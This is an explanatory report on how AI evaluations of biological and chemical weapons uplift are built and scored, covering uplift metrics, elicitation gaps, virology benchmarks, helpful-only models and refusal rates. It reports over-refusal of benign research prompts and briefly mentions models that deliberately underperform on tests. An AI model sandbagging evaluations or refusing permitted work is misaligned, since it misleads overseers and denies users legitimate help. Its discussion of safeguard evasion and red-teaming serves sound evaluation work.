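# Evaluating AI models for biological and chemical weapons uplift: how elicitation choices change the reported risk

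## What an uplift evaluation measures and what elicitation adds

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text that includes a good deal of biology and chemistry. They can explain a research paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. The same abilities could help someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon, so AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test how much a model would help them. Many leading developers have committed to running these tests regularly, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results. The tests are included in the companies' safety policies, in voluntary commitments to the White House and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

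An uplift evaluation measures how much better a person performs a task with access to an AI model than without it. A model that repeats what anyone could find with a search engine in five minutes gives almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four usages. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic similarly focuses on weapons risks but does not define how to measure uplift. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no human. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological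 laboratory* (2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving "real uplift" for cases where AI raises an untrained person's practical skill to the point of competent performance, so even a large improvement does not count if the person is still not competent.

### From an assumed attacker to a published result

An evaluation starts with an assumed attacker, because a lone actor, an organised group, a laboratory insider and a state would each use a model differently. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their lack of expertise and the difficulty of physical work. Groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment.

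An evaluation next needs a task that represents part of an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that direct studies of weapons development are rare, expensive, and limited by law and ethics. Evaluators therefore use written questions (a fixed set is called a benchmark) or a proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skills as a hazardous one.

Then the testers choose which version of the model to test. The public version has had safety training, which makes it refuse to answer some requests. It may also have a safety classifier, a separate system that detects and blocks hazardous requests or answers. For internal testing, developers also keep helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse. A refusal can completely hide a model's ability. In one of the tests that Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran for a 2026 study discussed below, a model that refused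 scored zero, the same as a model that lacked the knowledge to answer.

Someone then has to use the model, which can mean typing in one bare question or spending days building software around it. The evaluators also need a comparison, perhaps with people using only the internet or with human specialists, and a rule for turning answers into a score. The developer uses the score to make a risk decision, typically about whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Finally, the developer publishes some of the evidence and withholds some, because details of the tests could help an attacker.

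The checklist that McCaslin and colleagues propose covers much the same chain. It includes the threat the test is relevant to, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, how the testers used the model, the human baseline and the reasoning from result to risk. They want all this documented because readers cannot tell from a low score alone what caused it. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have used it badly, or safeguards that a determined user could bypass may have limited what it did during the test.

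### A model's ability and a person's gain

Evaluators can measure what a model does on its own or what a person does with the model, and neither result predicts the other well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements. The researchers gave difficult computer-based problems to people with little or no experience of complex biology. Some participants worked with several leading models, while others used only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The researchers also tested the models on questions with no human involved.

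Novices with models clearly outscored novices without them on most of the tests, but the models often scored higher still on their own. On a test of molecular biology technique, the standalone score was 0.492, against 0.253 for novices with models. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, it was 0.605 against 0.422. The average participant would apparently have scored higher by submitting a strong model's answer unchanged.

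A model's benchmark score can also understate, rather than overstate, what a person would achieve with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, people with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. That result deserves less weight because a few participants found exam questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

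### Difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

Suppose a fraction *p₀* of people succeed at a task without the model and a fraction *p₁* succeed with it. There are three common ways to express the uplift:

- the difference in success rates, *p₁ − p₀*;
- the risk ratio, *p₁ / p₀*;
- the odds ratio, *[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]*, which compares successes per failure.

"Risk" here is the statistician's word for probability and has nothing to do with danger. The measures can give very different impressions of the same result:

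| Success without model → with model | Difference (percentage points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 60% → 70% | 10 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 45% → 90% | 45 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

The first two rows have the same difference, ten more successes per hundred people, but a reader given only the risk ratios would think the first model far more dangerous than the second. The last two rows are an example from *What's the Risk*, a guide for medical researchers (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020). Both double the success rate, but one adds one success per thousand attempts and the other adds 450.

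If the concern is how many attacks will succeed, the difference in success rates is the natural measure, because the number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by *p₁ − p₀*. But a proxy task is usually much easier than a real attack, so evaluators should not expect a ten-point difference on the proxy to carry over. A risk ratio may carry over better if the model multiplies the chance of success by a similar factor on easy and hard tasks, but a proxy task cannot test that assumption. It is safest to publish both success rates so that readers can compute the measure they need.

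Odds ratios cause the most confusion. For any improvement, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio. The difference is small when success is rare and grows as success becomes more common. George and colleagues cite a review of obstetrics and gynaecology research in which 26% of 151 studies misread odds ratios as risk ratios. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a statistics tutorial, warns against reporting only relative measures, which can make a modest absolute change look large.

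Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate" than those without. Their main text gives an odds-ratio confidence interval for that figure (2.63 to 6.87) and adjusted accuracies of about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. Those accuracies give a risk ratio of about 3.4 and, using the rounded percentages, an odds ratio of about 3.9. The published 4.16 therefore looks like an odds ratio, but most people will read it as a risk ratio. The uplift is large by either measure, though somewhat smaller than the headline suggests.

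Which test shows the most uplift depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the same study, scores rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on a virology test and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about handling human pathogens. The pathogen test shows more uplift when measured by the difference (31 points against 23), but the virology test shows more when measured by the ratio (5.4 against 4.0).

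Uplift also depends on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced equipment are available to exploit it. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user and not comparing estimates from written tests directly with estimates from laboratories.

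### Elicitation, and why the best score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split up the problem, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The institute says elicitation could improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute, though it cites no study for the figure.

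Every evaluation uses some elicitation, even if only a bare question. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits its elicitation setup is ["really just a claim about a testing configuration"].

A setup is a complete way of using the model, including its prompt, tools and number of attempts. Testers try some of the possible setups and report the best score. That score cannot exceed the best score across all possible setups, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. Trying another setup can raise this bound but cannot lower it.

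The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation reports and the score a better setup would have obtained. Suppose a model scores 12% with a plain prompt and 31% with tools, and the testers report 31%. A month later, another team lets the same model check its own work and gets 45%. The first evaluation therefore had an elicitation gap of at least 14 points. The testers could not have determined the gap from their original result, because its size depends on setups that nobody had tried.

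A model that does well on a sound test under even one setup has the ability, but a low score cannot show safety by itself, because the testers may have missed the setup that works. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that current tests across the field are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

The lower-bound argument holds for true success rates, but measured scores also reflect luck, so the best score among several setups tends to be too high. If ten setups all have a true success rate of 30% and each is tested on 50 questions with independent errors, the best of the ten will score about 40% on average. Running the winning setup again on fresh questions removes most of this exaggeration. Leaked questions and generous marking can also inflate a score.

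### How much effort is enough

If more effort can always raise the score, testers need a reason to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers should look for the score reachable with about as much prompting, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and computing power as a motivated bad actor would use. It concedes that there is no clear boundary and leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

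*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains what it takes to get from a lower bound on a model's capability to an upper one. It distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets a limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, modifying it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets a limit on what the model might do of its own accord if something in its deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour, and it has to allow for a model that deliberately does badly on tests. Only human-bounding elicitation is relevant to uplift, because uplift is about people who seek a model's help.

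In human-bounding elicitation, a red team of specialists takes the attacker's place and probes the model for harmful abilities. If the team is at least as capable as the attacker, its best score should be an upper bound on what that attacker could get from the model. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists. The score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. Treating it as an upper bound for a particular attacker requires a judgement that the red team is at least as capable, which the test itself does not establish.

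The argument weakens when the attacker can use other people's work. No developer can assemble a red team to match the machine-learning research community, and published techniques keep improving. Redwood proposes forecasting these improvements and repeating the evaluation as methods advance, but this works only while the developer keeps control of the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a conservative margin. That is sensible, but developers have to guess the size of the elicitation gap to set the margin.

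### Crediting a novice with an expert's results

Evaluations can also overstate how much a model would help a novice. Specialists write most biology benchmarks, and their questions use the right terms and include only the relevant details, so much of the thinking is done before the model starts. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the answer and know what to ask next. A risk assessment that uses the model's score on specialists' questions to estimate uplift for novices therefore counts help that novices would not have obtained.

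*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) offers this as one explanation for why, in its laboratory trial, access to models did not significantly raise the rate at which novices completed the main sequence of tasks. Conversely, the paper acknowledges that participants may have used the models poorly, so the trial may understate what more proficient novices could do.

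*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' conversations by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. If so, part of the novices' disadvantage came from the models of that year, and it should shrink as models get better at working out what a confused user needs. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans expect that future trials could find greater uplift, which is reasonable but still a forecast.

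Written tests can also overstate a novice's ability because they leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. People dispute how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the term combines routine manual skills, which people can learn in days or weeks, with expert judgement, which takes years. They think the routine skills are a weaker barrier than critics suppose. Their argument doesn't establish how much a model speeds up learning these skills.

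When a model answers expert-written questions without tools, its score may both overstate the help a beginner would get and understate what a trained biologist with programming skills could extract. The AI Security Institute similarly points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, subject knowledge and access to computing power. It is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk overall, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and experts still disagree about whether novices or people with existing expertise would gain more.

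## How written tests of laboratory knowledge are built and scored

Written tests are the most common way to evaluate what a model knows about biology. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests are popular partly because people can compare the scores between companies and over time. The meaning of a score depends on who wrote the questions, what counts as a correct answer and which humans took the same test.

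### Making the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can help when laboratory work goes wrong. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what caused the problem or what to do next. Its main developer is SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

For the test in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six years), and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. Then people without the expertise tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and the team dropped any question they could answer.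 That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

The search check removes questions that would reveal little about uplift. However, passing it shows only that the people who searched didn't find the answer, and a more patient searcher might have.

The VCT covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work. The team left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that they considered too hazardous. The test therefore measures whether a model can give the kind of advice that usually takes years of training, not how dangerous its answers are. SecureBio argues that a model able to give this advice on benign methods could also give it on dangerous ones.

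Test makers usually keep such questions private because a model trained on them could repeat the answers from memory, and because some questions could help an attacker. Developers share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an Anthropic document quoted in *Biological weapons development*, TakeOverBench's page tracking scores on the test.

### Experts against models

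To get a baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their stated specialities. Ho and Berg note that the virologists averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access.

That is a surprisingly low score for specialists answering questions in their own field. SecureBio attributes it to the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed was the right solution. Individual virologists were poor at guessing that consensus. Models are better at it, perhaps because their training text contains the views of many specialists. The baseline represents a specialist working alone, but in a real laboratory a virologist with a failed experiment would ask colleagues, and a research group would probably do better.

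The table shows how scores have risen. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from TakeOverBench. SecureBio measured the rest, and its GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | VCT score | Percentile among the experts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | not given |
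| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | 100th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | not given |

The percentile is a fairer comparison than the raw score because it compares a model with each expert on only the questions that expert answered. The raw scores, 43.8% for o3 and 22.1% for the experts, come from different sets of questions, since models answered all 322 and each expert answered only some. By percentile, the first model to pass the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024.

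Percentiles are less reliable when experts answer few questions. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 on World Class Bio, another of SecureBio's tests, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Anyone can do very well or very badly on two questions by luck, so a percentile should be reported with the number of experts and the number of questions each one answered.

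### LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA and WMDP

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers a wider range of work than the VCT, with multiple-choice questions on DNA sequences, scientific figures, research tools and laboratory procedures. Developers often report results for only parts of it. ProtocolQA is the part closest to the VCT. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes it as 108 questions, each giving a laboratory procedure with one serious error planted in it and a choice of corrections.

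Ho and Berg consider ProtocolQA much less informative about risk than the VCT. Its question writers added invented errors to published procedures, and it is unclear whether real mistakes resemble them. An attacker could also avoid the problem by looking up the correct published version. VCT questions avoid both difficulties because they come from things that went wrong for working virologists.

The third common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which has 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions with four options each. Researchers also use it to develop ways of removing hazardous information from models. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. Knowing the answers may be necessary for some hazardous work, but it is far from enough to do that work.

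### How guessing changes the score

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 60. It will get about 15 of the guesses right and score 55%. In general, a test-taker who knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses among *n* options on the rest will score, on average:

*k + (1 − k) / n*

Partial knowledge raises the score further. If the same model can rule out two wrong options on every question it doesn't know, it will score about 70%.

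Guessing raises low scores more than high ones, which makes uplift look smaller. If people know 10% of the answers without a model and 40% with one, the risk ratio is 4 on open questions, where guessing rarely works. On four-option questions, guessing the rest brings the expected scores to 32.5% and 55%, so the ratio falls to about 1.7 and the difference shrinks from 30 points to 22.5, even though the model gave the same help.

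*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports an expert baseline of 60.5% on WMDP's biology questions and a score of 87.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini. If both guessed blindly whenever they didn't know, the experts knew about 47% of the answers and the model about 84%. Correcting for guessing this way widens the gap from 27 points to 36. Real test-takers don't guess blindly, so the corrected figures are rough.

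SecureBio's multiple-choice questions use a stricter rule: the model must select all the correct answers. If a question has five statements and any combination of them could be right, random guessing succeeds once in 32 attempts. Partly correct answers count as wrong, so a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time. A model can therefore score in the fifties even if it judges most individual statements correctly.

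Open questions avoid guessing because the test-taker has to produce the answer, but they are usually harder for people. The same 2025 framework report gives a human baseline of 79.0% on ProtocolQA, which lists the correction among the options, and 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, which asks the test-taker to find and correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Different people answered different questions, so the format explains only part of the gap. The choice of test still affects what a report can claim. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* puts o4-mini above the human baseline on BioLP-Bench, at 45.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 just below the human baseline on ProtocolQA, at 76.9%.

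### Partial credit and graders

An open answer may be partly right, so graders often use a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain. World Class Bio also lists things an answer must not contain, which stops a model from collecting points by mentioning every plausible point.

The evaluators then have to decide whether to average the points or count only the answers that reach a pass mark. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*, which presents a set of life-science research tasks, reports both. A task counts as passed if the answer earns at least 70% of the available points. If a model earns 65% on every task, its average is 65% and its pass rate is zero. If a new version earns 72% on every task, the average rises by only seven points but the pass rate rises to 100%, so someone looking only at pass rates would see a huge jump in ability. The average can also rise while the pass rate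 stays the same, when a model improves a lot on weak answers but none of them reaches 70%.

Specialist graders can recognise a correct answer that the question writer didn't foresee, but they are expensive and slow, so Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned to automatic grading for RAND in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of answers in the time a specialist needs for a few. It can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, for example by rewarding wrong answers that sound confident and mention the right terms. Evaluators should have specialists regrade a sample and publish how often the specialists and the model agree.

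The answer key can be wrong. SecureBio found a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. When models were much worse than specialists, it was reasonable to assume the specialists were right. That assumption is weaker now, and checking a disputed answer requires better specialists, more specialists, or an experiment.

### When a test stops being useful

WMDP's biology questions are saturated, meaning that the systems people want to compare all score near the top. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 83.2% for Qwen3-Coder and 78.1% for Code World Model, each plus or minus about two points. Anyone can download these four models, and two were built mainly for programming. The test can't separate the top two, and it leaves little room to show whether a much stronger model knows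 more.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for the questions that still separate models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, a test-taker of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

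*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The information a question gives about ability is *a²P(1 − P)*. This is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. At a 95% chance, the same question gives only about a fifth as much.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer very informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. An overall average can hide these gains. Suppose every recent model solves 80 of a test's 100 questions, and a new model raises the number of correct answers on the 20 harder questions from 5 to 12. The total rises only from 85% to 92%, but success on the harder questions rises from 25% to 60%.

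A score of about 54% on the VCT leaves room to measure improvement. But a model that already outscores every expert tested can't rank any higher against them, so further gains will show that models are improving without showing how much more useful they have become than a specialist.

### The case for harder tests

Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on these benchmarks probably adds little risk, while a good score is ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real work. A bad score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to elicit the model's ability. When models pass a test, developers lose a reason for reassurance but don't gain proof of danger. Harder tests could restore that reassurance, since models might still fail them.

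An even better test would be one that convinces sceptics if a model passes it. Developers and critics could agree beforehand on what result would justify expensive safeguards. Otherwise critics can respond to any result by pointing to another missing step, and developers can keep promising another test.

Making the questions more obscure doesn't achieve this on its own. World Class Bio has 96 questions about knowledge that only a few leading experts have, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it. That leaves some room for higher scores, but rare knowledge may not be what stops an attacker. A beginner is more likely to fail at something that any competent laboratory worker could fix. SecureBio has also modelled two tests on the VCT, one covering essential molecular biology methods and the other selected human pathogens. These come closer to testing for that kind of failure, but GPT-5.5 outscored all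 the experts tested on both.

### Testing agents on longer tasks

Another way to make a test harder is to ask for finished work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three computer-based tasks in molecular biology. The models worked as agents, meaning that they used software over many steps to complete each task, and they could write and run code. A program checked their output, which avoids the disagreements that come with human or model graders.

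Two of the tasks draw on well-documented laboratory methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores in all ten attempts at one of them, which involved programming a laboratory robot. The third task has no published method, and the models did worst on it. Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it didn't refuse.

The human scores need careful interpretation because many of the experts probably ran out of time. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. They paid them $200 for each completed task, told them not to use AI and allowed at most five hours per task. Between nine and thirteen people attempted each task, and the mean scores ran from 0.20 to 0.33. The experts spent 175 hours in all, or about five hours for each scored submission, and some would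 have done better with a week.

The human participants also lost marks for programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outpaced them most consistently at coding, and that motivation probably affected the scores too. Humans were most competitive on the task without a published method, which the article suggests may be the comparison most relevant to biosecurity. That seems right, because a biologist who is slow at Python could hire a programmer, so a model's beating that biologist at Python is weak evidence of biological ability.

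The benchmark understated what a model could do in one respect. Liu and colleagues had an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write instructions for a real robot in three harmless laboratory experiments. A person passed error messages back to the model until the instructions ran. All three experiments worked, a higher success rate than in the simulated version, probably because the model didn't always check its work when nobody required it to.

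Other evaluators are testing whether agents can operate specialised biological software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could take the first steps with such tools, which might reduce the expertise needed to use them. They call for further tests of whether agents can complete design work, because starting a program is much easier than getting a useful result from it.

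Liu and colleagues want benchmarks to cover the separate steps of a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. Their own three tasks cover only part of one such path. Even with full coverage, the estimate would depend heavily on whether the person using the model could notice failures and try again. A model with an independent 80% chance of success at each of ten steps would complete the sequence about 11% of the time without retries, and much more often with them. High scores on individual steps are consistent with either outcome, so evaluators would also need to test the steps together.

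### What a beginner could do with the answers

The objection that expert-written questions spare novices much of the thinking they would have to do in practice also applies to the VCT, and SecureBio accepts that it is partly true. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail on without experienced help. This is a good reason to think the test covers the right problems, but it is weaker evidence about novices because it assumes they can reach those problems and recognise them.

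Each VCT question is a single exchange, a limitation that Cai (2025) acknowledges on SecureBio's behalf in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Someone learning a method from a model would have a long conversation in which both made mistakes. A model that gives an excellent answer to a complete question might be poor at asking a confused user for missing details. Agent tests don't measure this skill either, because they don't involve a novice.

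Some skeptics put more weight on access to a laboratory and hand skills learned through practice. Ho and Berg agree that written tests barely measure these. They add that much tacit knowledge is not manual, so a high VCT score should still worry people who had considered tacit knowledge as a whole to be the main barrier. To find out how much of a model's knowledge reaches its users, researchers have to test people as they use the model. When Zhang and colleagues did this with written tests, novices using models beat the expert baseline on several of them.

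## Which version of the model is tested

Versions of one model with almost the same knowledge can score very differently on the same written test because some refuse to answer. The version tested also determines which attacker the result applies to.

| Version tested | Safeguards still in place | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Safety classifiers and the model's training to refuse | Someone who uses the service as the developer offers it |
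| Same model with the classifiers off | The model's training to refuse | Someone who has got past the classifiers, or a customer exempt from them |
| Helpful-only model | None | Someone who has got past every safeguard |
| Model that the tester has trained further | None, and the training may have added skill | Someone with a copy of the model and the means to retrain it |

A test of the public product shows what someone could get from it today without trying hard to defeat its safeguards, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the model needs safeguards. Suppose a developer promises stronger protection for any model that scores above 50%, tests a version that already refuses most of the questions, and gets 20%. The low score would suggest that the model doesn't need safeguards, even though the safeguards caused it. The developer should use the helpful-only score to decide whether a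 model needs safeguards, and a score with the safeguards switched on to judge whether they work. Researchers who run trials with people also have to choose whether to give participants a model with or without its safeguards.

A helpful-only model probably gives a generous estimate of what most attackers could get, because someone who tricks the public version may get only partial answers or lose their account. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI treated a helpful-only version of the company's o3 model as an upper bound on what an attacker could obtain by evading o3's refusals. An attacker who can train the model further could exceed that bound.

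Developers usually make a helpful-only version through extra training, which can change more than how often the model refuses. Wallace and colleagues report that their method can bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without a check like this, a low score from the helpful-only version might only mean that the extra training had damaged the model.

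### Counting refusals

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and correctly answers 45 of the other 60. Its score is 45% if refusals count as failures, but 75% (45 out of 60) if the testers drop the refused questions.

Neither figure measures the model's ability. The 45% figure counts every refusal as a lack of knowledge. It fairly describes what a user who accepts refusals would get, but it would rise if the developer relaxed the safeguards, even though the model had learned nothing. The 75% figure is based on the assumption that the model would have done equally well on the 40 questions it refused, getting 30 right. It could be too high if those questions are more specialised than the rest, or too low if they are easy questions that happen to mention a notorious pathogen.

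If a model refuses a fraction *r* of the questions, gets a fraction *a* of the answered ones right, and would have got a fraction *u* of the refused ones right, its score without refusals would be

*(1 − r)a + ru*

In the example, *r* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.75, but nobody knows *u*. The score without refusals could be anything from 45% (if *u* is 0) to 85% (if *u* is 1), and would be 65% if the model would have got half of the refused questions right. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate, so it would be only 5 percentage points wide if the model refused 5% of the questions. Testers can narrow the range only by getting answers to the refused questions, usually from a helpful-only version.

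SecureBio's April 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.5 includes extreme cases of refusals affecting scores. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the test about selected human pathogens and refused almost nothing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored higher when SecureBio excluded the questions they refused. GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 over 90%, so Opus 4's score came from fewer than a tenth of the questions. If SecureBio had counted refusals as failures, Opus 4 would have scored less than 10%, far behind GPT-5.5, but neither ranking shows which model knows more about pathogens.

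Lower refusal rates can also change how models compare. On World Class Bio, which tests rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% when its refusals were excluded, about ten points more than GPT-5.5. But it refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as failures would lower its score to about 53% and remove most of its lead.

Models sometimes refuse a task but still do part of it. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE, a set of tasks in which agents use specialised AI tools to design proteins. The model often declined a task, proposed a safer alternative, and then did work that met some of the original criteria. On one ABLE task, it stated a refusal in every attempt and still earned points. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores exclude all such attempts, so they leave out help that a user would have received. It would be better to grade the content of every response and record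 separately whether the model declined.

### BioTIER and changing safeguards

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured the refusals themselves. Their benchmark, also from SecureBio, has 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. The prompts fall into three risk tiers:

- 249 ask for the highest-risk information, which the team thinks models should refuse to give to general users;
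- 149 concern dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse, which the team would open to verified scientists but not to the public;
- 144 are benign, though some come close to a hazardous subject, and models should answer them.

The team sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models, without tools or follow-up questions. A request blocked by the provider's system counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. A warning followed by a real answer counted as an answer, and general remarks that didn't answer the question counted as a refusal.

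Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts in the two hazardous tiers. The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered only 76.3% of the benign prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. Average refusal rates can also hide gaps in particular topics. A single high-risk theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models should have refused but answered.

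These rates measure how often a model refuses, not how capable it is, because the graders didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model that answered every hazardous prompt with nonsense would get the worst possible score for caution but give an attacker nothing useful.

A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that a system recognises danger. A team led by Wintermute (2026) gave agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) address this in *RefusalBench* by writing each task in benign, borderline and dual-use forms that differ only in level of risk.

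Marshall and colleagues then repeated their test on four models. They used the same prompts and the same grading, but three of the four refusal rates changed a great deal:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

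With 398 prompts and ten attempts at each, chance would typically change a total by only about a point. Gemini's total changed probably because Google had added or tightened a classifier. In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, but in July almost all came from blocks in Google's system. The name "Gemini 3.1 Pro" stayed the same, and the underlying model may not have changed either.

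SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), published in November, reports faster changes. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Both changes came from blocks in the providers' systems. In the July repeat tests, the hazardous scores had changed and the benign ones had stayed almost the same, so testers can't assume either score will stay the same.

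### What outside testers can learn from the public product

Suppose a model would get 70% of a hazardous test right if it never refused, and it refuses easy and hard questions equally often. Testers who count refusals as failures would report a score of 38% if the model refused as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro refused BioTIER's hazardous prompts in May, and 19% if it refused as often as Gemini did in July. They might conclude that the model's ability had halved, even though only the safeguards had changed.

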